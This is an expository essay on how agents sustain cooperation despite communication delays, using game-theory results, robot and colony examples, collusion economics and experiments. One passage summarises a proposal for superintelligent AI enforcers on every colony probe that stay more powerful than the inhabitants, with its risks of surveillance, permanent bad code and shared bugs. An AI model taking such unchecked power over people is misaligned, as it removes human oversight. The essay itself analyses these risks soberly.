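One proposal has a civilisation and its colony exchange simulations of their main decision-makers before the colony ship leaves. Each side can then consult its simulation of the other instead of waiting for a reply. An accurate simulation would decide as the original would, given the same information, because a computation gives the same result wherever it runs. The method resembles imaginary play, in which a robot simulates its absent teammates, but the simulation has to predict what its subjects would want as well as where they would be.

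The simulations become outdated as the real decision-makers have new experiences, lose office or die. Small inaccuracies also add up over many people and long periods. Running a simulation repeatedly can average out random errors, but it cannot show how the real person has changed since it was made.

The two sides could prevent this by freezing their decision-makers' values, or by adopting a constitution that neither can change. They could then coordinate at any distance, but they would also preserve their mistakes. If they froze only their leaders' values, citizens would eventually live under rulers whose values they no longer shared. Freezing everyone's values would end moral and political development, and might leave both civilisations unable to adapt to new dangers.

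Alternatively, they could let values change and resynchronise regularly, by exchanging new simulations and discussing unexpected differences. They might do this once a century with Alpha Centauri. But this limits how far a civilisation can spread, since a simulation sent to Andromeda would be millions of years out of date when it arrived. A compromise is to fix a short constitution for everyone, let values vary within it, and resynchronise only among neighbours.

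Neither approach deals with a colony that deliberately breaks the agreement. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that punishment from another galaxy would come too late, and proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent AI as its own enforcer. The AI would remain more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would protect property rights, stop the colony from causing vast suffering or destroying its neighbours, and ensure that every departing probe carried a copy of the AI. It could also enforce contracts between distant colonies. Otherwise, it would leave the inhabitants to govern themselves.

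With an enforcer, everyone no longer has to keep the same values, but every enforcer has to keep the same code. Forethought acknowledges that a bad code could become permanent, that the enforcer would need extensive surveillance, and that identical enforcers could share a fatal bug. Using different designs would reduce the last risk but raise the chance that at least one design is flawed. If each design has an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, a single design gives a 1 percent chance that every enforcer fails. With ten designs, it is almost impossible for all of them to fail, but there is a 9.6 percent chance that at least one is flawed. Ten designs are therefore safer than one if a rogue colony can harm only itself, but riskier if it can destroy the rest.

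Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the enforcers would stick to a narrow code. The plan also lets legitimate authorities update that code, so the enforcers would again depend on messages. A new rule would reach some colonies millions of years before others, and each enforcer would have to verify that the update was genuine even though it could not get an answer from the sender in time.

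## How long a silence cooperation can survive when interests conflict

Forethought's enforcers are meant for colonies so far apart that punishment would come too late. The mining companies' robots lose contact for hours instead of millennia, so each can still threaten to stop cooperating once it learns that the other has cheated. The payoffs and how much the robots value the future determine how long they can be out of contact before this threat no longer deters cheating.

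### Contact on a fixed schedule

Suppose the robots play one prisoner's dilemma per round, with the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), and meet every k rounds to exchange complete logs of their actions. Between meetings, a robot cannot see its partner's actions. It also cannot see its own payoffs, because the payoffs would reveal those actions. Both robots play grim trigger, but each can respond to a defection only after seeing it in a log.

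A robot that intends to cheat does best to start right after a meeting and carry on until the next, because grim trigger punishes one defection as heavily as k of them. It gains T−R in each of those k rounds, for a discounted total of (T−R)(1−δᵏ)/(1−δ). From the next meeting on, it loses R−P in every round, which is worth (R−P)δᵏ/(1−δ) today. Cooperation holds if the loss is at least as large as the gain:

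(R−P)δᵏ ≥ (T−R)(1−δᵏ), or δᵏ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With k = 1, this is the condition for robots that see every move. With the payoffs above, δᵏ must be at least 0.5. At δ = 0.95, the longest gap that meets this condition is 13 rounds. Cooperating forever is then worth 60, and defecting is worth 58.9. With a gap of 14 rounds, defecting is worth 61.0, so the agreement fails. At δ = 0.99, the longest gap is 68 rounds.

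If δ is the probability of another round, a survey with δ = 0.95 lasts 20 rounds on average, and the longest gap in contact that cooperation can survive is 13 rounds, about two-thirds of that. If the payoff from cheating drops to T = 4, the ratio falls to one-third and the longest gap rises from 13 rounds to 21. If instead the job is winding down and all payoffs shrink by 2 percent per round, the effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, and the longest gap falls from 13 rounds to 9.

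These figures assume that each meeting reveals the truth. If a robot can edit its log, its partner has nothing reliable to act on. The companies would need evidence that is hard to fake, such as sealed logs, and that covers the whole time between meetings. If a meeting shows only what each robot is doing at that moment, a robot can prospect for k−1 rounds and chart hazards in the last one, and no discount factor is high enough to deter it. If the evidence is also noisy, the robots need a statistical test before they punish, as in *Test-then-Punish* (2026).

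Competition regulators, who want to prevent this kind of cooperation, use the same condition to judge how easily companies could keep prices high without an explicit agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, describes two firms that share a market, either of which can capture all of it by undercutting the other. If the firms set their prices for k periods at a time, they can sustain the high price only if δᵏ is at least one half. Longer periods make this harder, which the US government has exploited by buying vaccines in bulk. The suppliers then bid against each other less often, and each has more to gain from undercutting the rest.

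Collusion is harder with more firms, because each earns a smaller share by cooperating but can still take the whole market by cheating. With n firms, collusion requires δᵏ to be at least 1 − 1/n. At δ = 0.95, two firms can collude with prices fixed for up to 13 periods at a time, three firms for up to 7, and ten firms for up to 2.

### Why unpredictable contact deters better

Now suppose the robots have no schedule, and each round ends in contact with probability p, whatever happened before. The number of rounds until the next contact, N, is then random. A defector still gains T−R per round before contact and loses R−P per round after it, so the earlier calculation applies with the average of δᴺ in place of δᵏ. That average is

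pδ + p(1−p)δ² + p(1−p)²δ³ + … = pδ/(1−(1−p)δ),

and it must be at least (T−R)/(T−P). Solving for p gives

p ≥ (1−δ)(T−R) / (δ(R−P)).

At δ = 0.95, p must be at least 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, so the average gap can be at most 19 rounds. A fixed gap of 19 rounds would fail, since 0.95¹⁹ is about 0.38.

| Discount factor | Longest fixed gap | Longest average gap with random contact |
|---|---|---|
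| 0.9 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 999 |

Part of the advantage comes from discounting. If gaps of 9 and 29 rounds are equally likely, the average gap is still 19, but the average of δᴺ rises from 0.38 to 0.43, because a possible early contact strengthens the threat more than a possible late one weakens it.

The timing of meetings also affects how tempted a robot is to cheat. On a fixed schedule, the temptation is greatest just after a meeting, when the robot can cheat for the whole gap. One round before the next meeting, it can gain only a single round's profit, so the threat is far stronger than it needs to be. If the chance of contact is the same in every round, the strength of the threat stays constant.

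This works only if the robots stay uncertain throughout the gap. Suppose they know that each gap will last either 1 round or 37, with equal probability. The average gap is again 19, and the average of δᴺ at the start of a gap is 0.55, which looks high enough for cooperation. But if the first round passes without contact, both robots know that the next contact is 36 rounds away. Since 0.95³⁶ is only 0.16, both will defect.

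Suppose each random contact reveals only the current round rather than a full log. Defecting in one round gains T−R and carries a probability p of losing R−P in every later round. This is worthwhile only if p is below the same threshold as before, so under these assumptions random contact deters defection as well as it would with a full log.

Inspections provide some evidence on timing, although an inspector, unlike a partner, could not cheat in return. Inspections of US nursing homes are unannounced but tend to follow a predictable schedule. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi) found that homes reduced their efforts after an inspection, when another was unlikely, and increased them as the next approached. Patient survival fell and rose with those efforts.

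*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) compared inspection schedules in a field experiment with vendors of hake, a fish that inspectors were trying to stop them from selling. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often when visits were frequent and predictable as under any other combination of frequency and predictability. Frequent, regular visits had given them the most chances to learn the schedule. More contact can therefore weaken deterrence if it makes the next contact easier to predict.

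Foreseeable changes in the stakes also make cheating more attractive. In the model of Ivaldi and colleagues, two firms with steady demand need a discount factor of 0.5 to sustain collusion. If demand is randomly 50 percent above or below average in each period, they need 0.6. If it alternates between those two levels, they need about 0.63, because a firm that cheats when demand is high knows its punishment will begin when demand is low. Robots that expect to cross a rich seam of ore during the next gap in contact have a similar incentive to cheat.

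### When the next contact may never come

Suppose the robots again meet every k rounds, but before each meeting the link fails permanently with probability m. Both robots learn of the failure when they miss a meeting. Neither can hold the other to account any longer, so both defect from then on.

A cheating robot now loses future cooperation only if the next meeting takes place. The chance of a dead link therefore reduces the weight of everything after that meeting, just as discounting does, and the condition becomes

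(1−m)δᵏ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The table gives the longest fixed gap that satisfies it with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Chance that the next contact never comes (m) | Longest gap at δ = 0.95 | Longest gap at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 68 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 58 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 46 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 33 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 18 |
| 0.5 | none | none |

At m = 0.5, cooperation fails however patient the robots are and however often they plan to meet. If the gap between meetings is already close to the limit, even a small chance of permanent link failure is enough to end cooperation. At δ = 0.95, cooperation survives a failure chance of up to 2.6 percent with a gap of 13 rounds, and up to 35 percent with a gap of 5 rounds. These figures apply to each gap separately. If the link is equally likely to fail in any round, a longer gap is therefore more likely to include a failure, even though cooperation can survive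 only a lower chance of one.

When contact is random, the robots have no missed appointment to show them that the link is dead, so they can only judge from the length of the silence. Suppose that in each round they make contact with probability 0.1 and lose the link permanently with probability 0.01. The chance that the link is dead is about 17 percent after 10 rounds of silence and about 74 percent after 30. As the silence continues, each robot has less reason to fear the consequences of cheating, and each knows that the same is true of the other. They could agree on a latest date for contact, but contact would then be easier to predict as that date approached.

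### Answering late on purpose

So far, both robots have learned everything at the same moment. In practice, reports may arrive with different delays, and a robot may not know what the others have seen. Suppose robot A learns that B has defected and stops cooperating with it. If C has not heard about B's defection, it may mistake A's punishment of B for a new defection and punish A.

Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, solve this by having players wait for reports before they respond. If no report takes more than K rounds to arrive, they split play into K+1 interleaved games, which they call threads. With K = 9, the first of the ten threads consists of rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on, and the second of rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on. In round 21, a player considers only rounds 1 and 11, and by then everyone has the reports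 on both.

Each thread is therefore an ordinary repeated game without delays, but its rounds are ten apart, so its discount factor is δ¹⁰, or δᴷ⁺¹ in general. If cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 without delays, it now requires δ¹⁰ ≥ 0.5, or δ ≥ 0.933. The minimum δ is 0.71 when K = 1 and 0.966 when K = 19. A maximum delay of 9 rounds requires the same δ as meeting every 10 rounds, because a defector can cheat once in each of the ten threads before any punishment begins.

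Every report has to identify the round it describes so that the recipient can assign it to a thread. In one of the paper's examples, two friends mail each other gifts, and the postmarks identify the round.

Two robots playing grim trigger would gain nothing from waiting, since they could punish a defection as soon as they heard of it. Threads are useful because they also work for other games and strategies. Players who are patient enough can sustain the same payoffs with bounded delays as without delays. With ten threads, for example, two tit-for-tat players would each copy what the other did ten rounds earlier. They needed a δ of at least 2/3 without delays, so they now need at least the tenth root of 2/3, or about 0.96.

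Threads are harder to use when the players' surroundings change. *Games with Delays* (Berwanger and van den Bogaard, 2015) considers games that move between states, where a player can continue a thread only when the game returns to the state where that thread paused. The wait can be any length, so the method gives no guarantee for discounted payoffs. It works for certain payoffs that depend only on the long run, such as the average per round, provided every player always knows the current state.

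#### Delays without a limit

If a report can take any length of time, no number of threads guarantees that it will arrive before it is needed, but using more threads makes late reports rarer. Suppose a report that has not yet arrived has a 20 percent chance of arriving in each round. About 11 percent of reports then come too late with 10 threads, and about 0.1 percent with 30. But 30 threads require a discount factor of at least 0.977, even before allowing for late reports.

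Because some reports still arrive late or not at all, a player cannot be sure that its partner has seen what it was supposed to see. Fudenberg and colleagues prove two results for this case. The first is that two sufficiently patient players can cooperate without exchanging messages if the reports they receive are almost perfectly accurate and the chance of a report never arriving is small enough. The players' strategies divide each thread into blocks of rounds. At the start of a block, a player's best course does not depend on what either player saw in earlier blocks, so a very late report gives neither player a reason to change course.

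The second result covers any number of players who receive the same noisy signal at different times and then tell one another what they have seen. If their messages conflict, or if nobody has seen anything, they punish this by abandoning cooperation in that thread. A player that has seen nothing will admit it only if it expects someone else to have seen the signal. Otherwise, it would rather invent a report than trigger the punishment. A blackout that hits everyone at once violates this condition, because a player with no news can infer that the others probably have none either. Fudenberg and colleagues believe a different method would work when delays are strongly correlated, but they do not prove it.

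Both results show that cooperation is possible if players are patient enough, but neither gives a simple figure like 0.933 for the patience required. Both also hold the distribution of delays fixed as players become more patient. The authors expect cooperation to survive if long delays also become somewhat more common, but do not know how large an increase it could survive.

### Witnesses and alarms

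In a group, one player who sees a defection immediately can make up for long delays before others see it. Kinateder's *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (2009) gives an example with three players. Each gets 3 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. A lone defector gets 4, but only 2 once a second player also defects. If everyone sees every move immediately, grim trigger requires a discount factor of at least 1/3. If two of the players see each other's moves one round late, the minimum rises to about 0.41.

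A discount factor of 0.5 is enough to sustain cooperation, however long that delay becomes, if at least one other player sees each player's moves immediately. When a player defects, that observer stops cooperating at once, which cuts the defector's payoff from 4 to 2, less than it would have earned by cooperating. Two robots behind a ridge have no such observer, so the discount factor they need approaches 1 as the delay grows.

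Some players have agents in many places. For example, two security companies may each run a program on every server in a network. On each server, the two programs can share threat data or withhold it, and withholding saves effort whatever the other program does. The companies therefore face a prisoner's dilemma on every server, and each company's programs can warn one another about cheating on other servers.

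Monderer and Tennenholtz (1999), in *Distributed Games*, analysed such a game with messages that arrive instantly. There are n sites, and the players' agents play once at each, in a random order. An agent knows which site it is at and what messages it has received, but not how many sites have already been played. Agents cooperate unless they have received a message. An agent that sees a defection broadcasts an alarm, and every agent that receives it defects.

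The game has a fixed number of rounds, which would normally rule out cooperation. Cooperation survives here because an agent that has heard nothing cannot tell whether it is first or last. With three sites, a player that tells one agent to defect gets 7, 9 or 11 in total, depending on whether that site comes first, second or third. The average is 9, the same as it would get by cooperating everywhere, so three sites are just enough to sustain cooperation with these payoffs.

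The agents must be able to send alarms, but they cooperate only because they send no other messages. If every agent announced that it had played, the last agent would know that it was last and would defect. Under the equilibrium strategies any message triggers defection, so a player would not profit from having its agents use messages to count the rounds.

Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication*, add delays. Alarms now travel from site to site, and the slowest takes τ rounds to reach its destination. They prove that full cooperation is an equilibrium if

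T ≤ R + (R−P) × (n−τ)(n−τ−1) / ((2n−τ)(τ+1)).

The right-hand side has to be at least 5 for the robots' payoffs. With ten sites, it takes these values:

| Longest alarm delay (τ) | Right-hand side | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | Yes |
| 1 | 6.8 | Yes |
| 2 | 5.1 | Yes |
| 3 | 4.2 | No |

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so cooperation may still be possible at τ = 3. The proof assumes the worst case, in which every alarm takes as long as the slowest one and the defecting player gets 5 in every round until the alarm arrives. On that assumption, a defector averages 32.6 over the ten sites at τ = 3, compared with 30 for cooperating. But a player can seldom get that much. If it tells all its agents to defect, the first alarm goes out in the first round, and even with the slowest alarms the player gets 5 four times and 1 six times, for a total of 26. If it tells just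 one agent to defect, the others do not know when to join in.

In large networks, the condition depends on the delay as a share of the whole game. With 100 sites, it holds for delays of up to 28 rounds, and as the number of sites grows, the limit approaches 29 percent of that number. Mordo and colleagues note that many online networks have a few hubs with very many connections. In such networks, the longest delay grows more slowly than the number of sites, so cooperation becomes easier to sustain as the network expands. If the longest delay is about as long as the whole game, the condition cannot hold.

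### From a possible equilibrium to an actual one

The gap formulas assume that the robots never know which contact will be the last. If they know, both will defect after that contact whatever their logs contain, so it cannot deter cheating in the gap before it. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier gap, and cooperation fails in all of them, as it does in every round of a repeated game when players know which round is the last.

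A little uncertainty can prevent this collapse. Monderer and Tennenholtz cite a 1982 result by David Kreps and colleagues on prisoner's dilemmas with a known last round. If there is any chance that one player is committed to tit-for-tat, every equilibrium of a standard type comes close to full cooperation in a long enough game. Other results rely instead on uncertainty about the number of rounds, or on players that cannot count that many rounds.

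Even when the conditions hold, cooperation is only one of many equilibria, which also include constant defection and lopsided arrangements. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) describes how patient players with perfect monitoring can sustain any payoffs above what each could secure alone by rotating through different combinations of actions. For example, robot A might prospect every third round while robot B always charts hazards. A would then average 3.67 per round and B only 2, but B would still accept this if the alternative were mutual defection at 1.

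Shedlezki and Agmon (2026), in *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, study two travellers who can save time by passing certain points together, such as a gate that opens faster for two. Each plans a complete route in advance and cares only about its own arrival time. At least one equilibrium always exists, and in any that involves cooperation, the travellers join up once, travel part of the way together, and then separate. There may be several equilibria, some better for one traveller and some for the other, so Shedlezki and Agmon use rules from bargaining theory to choose among them.

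Ivaldi and colleagues concede that economic theory is little help in predicting whether firms will settle on a collusive equilibrium, or which one. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) similarly criticises the thread result for proving that cooperation is possible under delay without investigating how delay affects actual behaviour.

Agents can improve their chances by agreeing on terms before they separate. In a repeated game that meets the conditions, unlike in a single prisoner's dilemma, neither robot gains by breaking an agreement that the other intends to keep. The agreement has to define cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether a Christmas promotion violates an unspoken understanding to keep prices high. The mining companies would have to decide in advance whether a robot that stops for ten minutes to sample a promising rock has defected, because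 neither robot can ask during the silence.

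## Why reporting only now and then can be enough when observation is noisy

Even if the mining companies agree on what counts as cheating, neither may be able to tell whether it has happened. The gap formulas assumed accurate logs, but a robot may have only noisy signs of its partner's work, such as how often its wheels sink where the partner's chart shows firm ground. Dust and loose gravel sometimes make the wheels sink even when the partner has charted carefully, and a careless chart sometimes causes no trouble.

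If a robot punishes every bad sign, cooperation soon ends by accident, but if it ignores them all, its partner can prospect in every round. The robots need a rule that deters cheating while harming honest robots as little as possible, and under some conditions they do better by looking at the evidence less often.

### One test for a whole block

In the simplest case, both robots see the same evidence. Suppose a satellite grades the shared chart after each round. The grade is poor 20 percent of the time if both robots charted, and 60 percent of the time if either prospected. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a robot that prospects for one round gains 2 points and raises the chance of a poor grade by 40 percentage points. To deter this, a poor grade must lower the robot's expected future payoff by at least 2/0.4 = 5 points. After a poor grade, the robots could toss a shared coin to decide whether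 to defect from then on, with the coin weighted to give the required expected loss.

Honest robots also get a poor grade in one round out of five, so they lose an average of 0.2 × 5 = 1 point per round and earn 2 points instead of 3. More patient robots do no better under this rule, because the penalty for a poor grade must still be 5 points.

Suppose the satellite holds back its grades for three rounds, and the robots punish only if all three are poor. Honest robots fail this test with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If each round were tested separately, they would fail at least once in 49 percent of three-round blocks. One round of cheating raises the chance of failing the combined test by only 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016, so the punishment must be harsher, at 2/0.016 = 125 points. Honest robots still have an expected loss of 0.008 × 125 = 1 point, but per block instead of per round. A robot that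 cheats in all three rounds gains 6 points but loses an extra 26 on average, because its chance of failure rises to 21.6 percent.

In general, let *a* be the chance of a poor grade when both robots cooperate and *b* the chance when one defects. The expected loss per block is (T−R)*a*/(*b*−*a*), however long the block is. Allowing for discounting, the robots in this example earn an average of

3 − 1/(1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹)

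per round with blocks of k rounds, which is close to 3 − 1/k if they are very patient.

| Rounds per block (k) | Chance that honest robots fail | Punishment needed, in points | Average payoff of very patient robots | Lowest workable δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5 | 2.00 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 4% | 25 | 2.50 | 0.947 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 125 | 2.67 | 0.987 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 625 | 2.75 | 0.997 |

The idea comes from *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991). *Reputation and Information Lag* (Obara and Bhaskar, 2019) describes its model as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players see the latest k signals only every k rounds, and their payoff approaches that of full cooperation as k grows.

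### Why the results must stay hidden

The three-round test works only if the robots do not learn the grades early. Suppose the satellite releases the first grade at once. Four times out of five, that grade is good. The block can then no longer fail, and a robot can prospect for the remaining two rounds without risk. If the first grade is poor, cheating in the second round raises the chance of failure by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, an average loss of 10 points for the robot.

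A robot that has not seen the first grade has to average these cases. It expects to lose 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 points by cheating, which is what it would gain. The same punishment therefore deters a robot that hasn't seen the grade, but fails four times out of five against one that has. A harsher punishment would not help after a good first grade, because the block could not fail whatever the robot did.

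### Longer blocks need more patience

Pearce and colleagues point out that with perfect monitoring, faster reporting has the same effect as greater patience. A longer gap between accurate logs can therefore only make cooperation harder. When evidence is noisy, a longer gap also makes it easier to tell whether an agent cooperated, but it delays the punishment and requires a much larger one.

The most a robot can lose is the value of all future cooperation, which limits the length of a block. At δ = 0.95, the robots can use blocks of two rounds and earn 2.49 points per round, but a three-round block would need a larger threat than they can make. With accurate logs, robots with the same δ could go 13 rounds between meetings.

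The robots can be less patient if the test is less extreme. Suppose they use four-round blocks and punish if at least three of the four grades are poor. Honest robots then fail the test 2.7 percent of the time, and very patient ones earn 2.65 points per round. This is almost as much as with the three-round test in the table, but the robots need a δ of only about 0.972 instead of 0.987.

How much the delay in reports varies matters as well as its average. Obara and Bhaskar consider a firm that can secretly cut quality and whose customers may learn about each product after a lag. Suppose cutting quality would double the firm's profit for one round and triple the chance of a bad product. If news is immediate, a very patient firm can earn at most 0.5 per round, where 1 is the payoff with full trust. A lag of exactly one round raises this maximum to 0.75. If the lag is equally likely to be zero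 or two rounds, the average is still one round, but the maximum is only 0.71.

The payoff depends on the expected wait before the first news of any product arrives, and random lags shorten that wait. The possibility of early contact strengthened the threat when logs were accurate, but when observation is noisy, early news interrupts the pooling of evidence.

How much the players gain from pooling depends on whether the evidence shows who cheated. A poor satellite grade does not show which robot prospected, so the robots can only punish both and lose the value of their cooperation. If the evidence points to one robot, they can instead make that robot chart alone for a time while its partner prospects. The pair then earns 5 points per round instead of 6, and most of what the suspect loses goes to its partner.

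Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) prove in *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives* that when players can shift payoffs in this way, very patient players gain little by withholding signals. In games with finitely many actions, the shortfall from full cooperation shrinks in proportion to √(1−δ) when signals are public. Withholding them reduces the shortfall by at most a factor of about √(−ln(1−δ)), apart from constants. Raising δ from 0.99 to 0.9999 cuts √(1−δ) tenfold, but increases √(−ln(1−δ)) only from 2.1 to 3.0. Pooling signals makes the test more accurate, but it needs larger punishments, which leave less room for shifting payoffs between players, and the two effects nearly cancel. Pearce and colleagues found a large benefit because their players could not tell who had defected.

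All these results assume that players follow the equilibrium. *Cooperative Institutions* (Evdokimov and Rahman, 2014) reports a laboratory test in which delaying noisy information lowered people's earnings.

### Private records and honest reports

When each robot has only its own record of sinking wheels, the robots have to report what they saw. *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Compte, 1998) describes players who store their observations and reveal them together at the end of each block. As with the satellite grades, this lets the players give up less to deter cheating. But a robot that reports a block full of bad signs may trigger a punishment that also hurts itself, so it may prefer to report that all went well.

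A third robot can solve this problem. If C's report determines how much A owes B, C neither gains nor loses by telling the truth. For three or more players, Compte proves a folk theorem in which players threaten to return to an equilibrium of the game played once, such as mutual defection. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that is better for all of them than that equilibrium. Compte's result for two players is weaker, but they can almost always approximate an efficient outcome.

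According to Obara's *Folk Theorem with Communication* (2005), Compte's proof also requires that players learn nothing from their own observations about what the others have seen. Real observations are often correlated. On a clear day, both robots' wheels may run smoothly, so a robot that has had an easy week can infer that its partner probably has no complaints either. Halfway through a block, it may be almost certain that no punishment is coming and start to prospect. A punishment harsh enough to deter it even then would reduce honest robots' payoffs too much. Even a slight correlation can cause this problem, because blocks have to be very long to bring payoffs close to those of full cooperation.

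Obara's solution is to score each round by comparing the players' reports, in such a way that a player's own observations do not help it to predict its score. Suppose each robot estimates in every round whether the ground was firm or loose, and a robot that charts gets a better estimate than one that prospects. If A charted and found firm ground, B also finds it firm 90 percent of the time. If A charted and found loose ground, B finds it firm 30 percent of the time. If A prospected, these figures are 70 and 50 percent, because A's estimate tells it less about B's. At the end of the block, the robots use a shared random draw to give A a bad mark for each round with the following probabilities:

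| | B reports firm | B reports loose |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports firm** | 15% | 65% |
| **A reports loose** | 55% | 5% |

If A charted, found firm ground and says so, its chance of a bad mark is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 65 = 20 percent. If it charted, found loose ground and says so, the chance is 0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 5, which is also 20 percent. Lying about either finding raises the chance to 50 percent. If A prospected, the chance is at least 30 percent whatever it reports. The robots punish A only if every round in the block earns a bad mark. Since A's own observations do not change its estimate of how the block is going, it has the same reason to chart and report truthfully in the last round as in the first.

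Obara proves that sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to any outcome that is better for all of them than an equilibrium of the single game, even with only two players and correlated observations. The theorem requires that, whatever a cooperating player observes, its partners' observations follow a pattern that no mixture of other actions and observations could imitate. Only one player has to meet this condition. The other players' rewards and penalties can depend on each round separately, because that player receives whatever they lose, so no value is wasted.

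### When agents cannot cooperate without talking

Compte and Obara show that occasional reports are enough for patient players, but they do not show that reports are necessary. Awaya and Krishna give an example in which reports are necessary. Each player sees one of two signals, and each signal appears half the time whatever anyone does. The two players' signals almost always match if both cooperate, but match only half the time if either defects.

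A player learns nothing about its partner's conduct from its own signal alone. Without talk, defection goes unnoticed, so the only equilibrium payoff is that of mutual defection, however patient the players are. With talk, the players can report their signals after every round and cooperate until two reports differ. If the two robots have δ = 0.9 and their signals differ 1 percent of the time when both cooperate, they earn an average of 2.83 points per round, compared with 1 without talk. A robot that prospects for one round expects only 2.23, because its report will fail to match half the time whatever it says. Each robot also does better by reporting honestly, since a false report after a round of cooperation would almost certainly cause a mismatch.

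The rule tolerates no error, so it works badly when there are many possible signals or many players. For such cases, Awaya and Krishna construct a score that makes punishment only slightly more likely when reports nearly agree.

Their general theorem covers signals that contain a little information about the other player's conduct. Its first part gives an upper bound on what players can earn without talk, which depends on their discount factor and on how much one player's action can change the probabilities of what the others see. Suppose that mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma pays 2 and mutual defection pays 0, that defection can change those probabilities by at most 2 percentage points in total, and that the signals of cooperating players differ 2 percent of the time. With a discount factor of 0.8, two players who earn equal amounts can get at most 0.768 each without talk, but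 there is an equilibrium with talk in which each gets 1.887.

At δ = 0.95, the same formula gives a limit of 4.3. This is more than either player can earn, so the limit no longer rules anything out, which is consistent with Sugaya's folk theorem without communication. Very patient players can wait for weak evidence to accumulate, so they don't have to compare reports as less patient players do.

Communication does not always help. If the signals match closely only when both players defect, a cheating player can report a random signal and look exactly like an honest one. Communication is also not always necessary when monitoring is poor. Awaya and Krishna describe a variant of rock–paper–scissors in which players who choose the same move also see the same signal, and use it to choose their next move. A player who deviates can no longer predict its partner's next move, which is enough to deter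 deviation when δ is at least 3/11.

### Large groups whose members rarely meet

In a large group, a robot may see exactly what its partner does but not meet that partner again for a long time. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, analyse N players who are paired at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player sees and remembers its partner's identity and action. Each player also has a small, independent probability of being a "bad type" who always defects.

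With 1,000 players, any two meet about once every 999 rounds. At a discount factor of δ = 0.99, a payoff that far ahead is worth less than 0.01 percent of the same payoff now, so a player has little to fear from the partner it cheats. Deterring cheating therefore requires other players to respond as well.

In earlier models without bad types, players could sustain cooperation without talking. Anyone who saw a defection began defecting against everyone, and the threat of this contagion deterred players from defecting in the first place. But if each of 1,000 players has a 1 percent chance of being a bad type, the group almost certainly contains some, and contagion will start whatever the others do. The group therefore has to single out individual defectors. Without talk, players learn about one another only from their partners' actions, and each action, "cooperate" or "defect", conveys at most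 one bit. Keeping track of N players takes roughly N bits, and therefore roughly N rounds.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, without communication, average payoffs fall to those of mutual defection as the number of players, N, becomes very large compared with 1/(1−δ), the average number of rounds in a game when δ is the chance of another round. This holds even if each player is allowed a few extra bits of information per round. But if players could look up their current partner's record, even an infinitely large group could sustain cooperation, because each player would get the one piece of information it needed.

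Letting players talk before each round also restores cooperation. In the simpler of two constructions, each player keeps a blacklist of those it believes have defected against an honest player. Partners exchange lists when they meet, and players defect only against those on their lists. Nobody gains by lying about others, because listing a player affects only how others treat that player. The number of players who know about a defection can double each round, so the news could reach 1,000 players in ten rounds and a million in twenty, though in practice it takes longer because informed players sometimes meet each other. Cooperation is therefore possible when the logarithm of N, rather than N, is small compared with 1/(1−δ), and Sugaya and Wolitzky show that this condition is close to the best possible.

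The blacklist rule is only approximately an equilibrium. A player who discovers that nearly everyone is a bad type has no reason to keep cooperating with the few who are not, and the fear that others may know this can spread. A more complicated construction avoids the problem by dividing play into blocks. Players cooperate only after learning from others that enough of the group is honest. They also label each piece of news with the names of everyone who passed it on, so that others can check a report about a player through a chain that does not include that player. Neither construction guarantees that honest players' strategies remain best whatever the bad types say. The paper leaves open what happens when some members spread malicious reports.

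Players do not have to talk every time they interact, or talk to the people they play with. In an extension of the model, conversations and prisoner's dilemmas follow separate schedules. Cooperation is possible if players interact often and the interval between conversations, multiplied by the logarithm of N, is short compared with how far ahead they look. If 1,000 players talk only every tenth round, news of a defection takes at least 100 rounds to reach everyone. With a discount factor δ of 0.99, a punishment 100 rounds away has 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one, but with δ at 0.999 it has 90 percent. If conversations are so rare that two given players meet far more often than either talks to anyone, cooperation in a large group fails, as it does without talk.

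## What experiments with people show about how often to talk

Repeated games usually have many equilibria, so theory alone cannot show how people will play. Several laboratory experiments have varied how often players can talk or see each other's moves.

### How quickly players can respond

In Friedman and Oprea's experiment, anonymous pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds without exchanging messages, then changed partners. In one condition, players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and their partners saw the change almost at once. In another, the minute had eight steps, and players saw their partner's choice only at the end of each step. In a third, only each player's final choice counted, and partners saw it when the minute was over.

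Players earned 10 points for a full minute of mutual cooperation and 0 for a full minute of being exploited. The temptation payoff was 14 or 18, and the payoff for mutual defection was 4 or 8. The table gives the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation once they had some practice.

| Temptation and punishment payoffs | Response at any moment | Eight steps | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
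| 14 and 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 and 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 and 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
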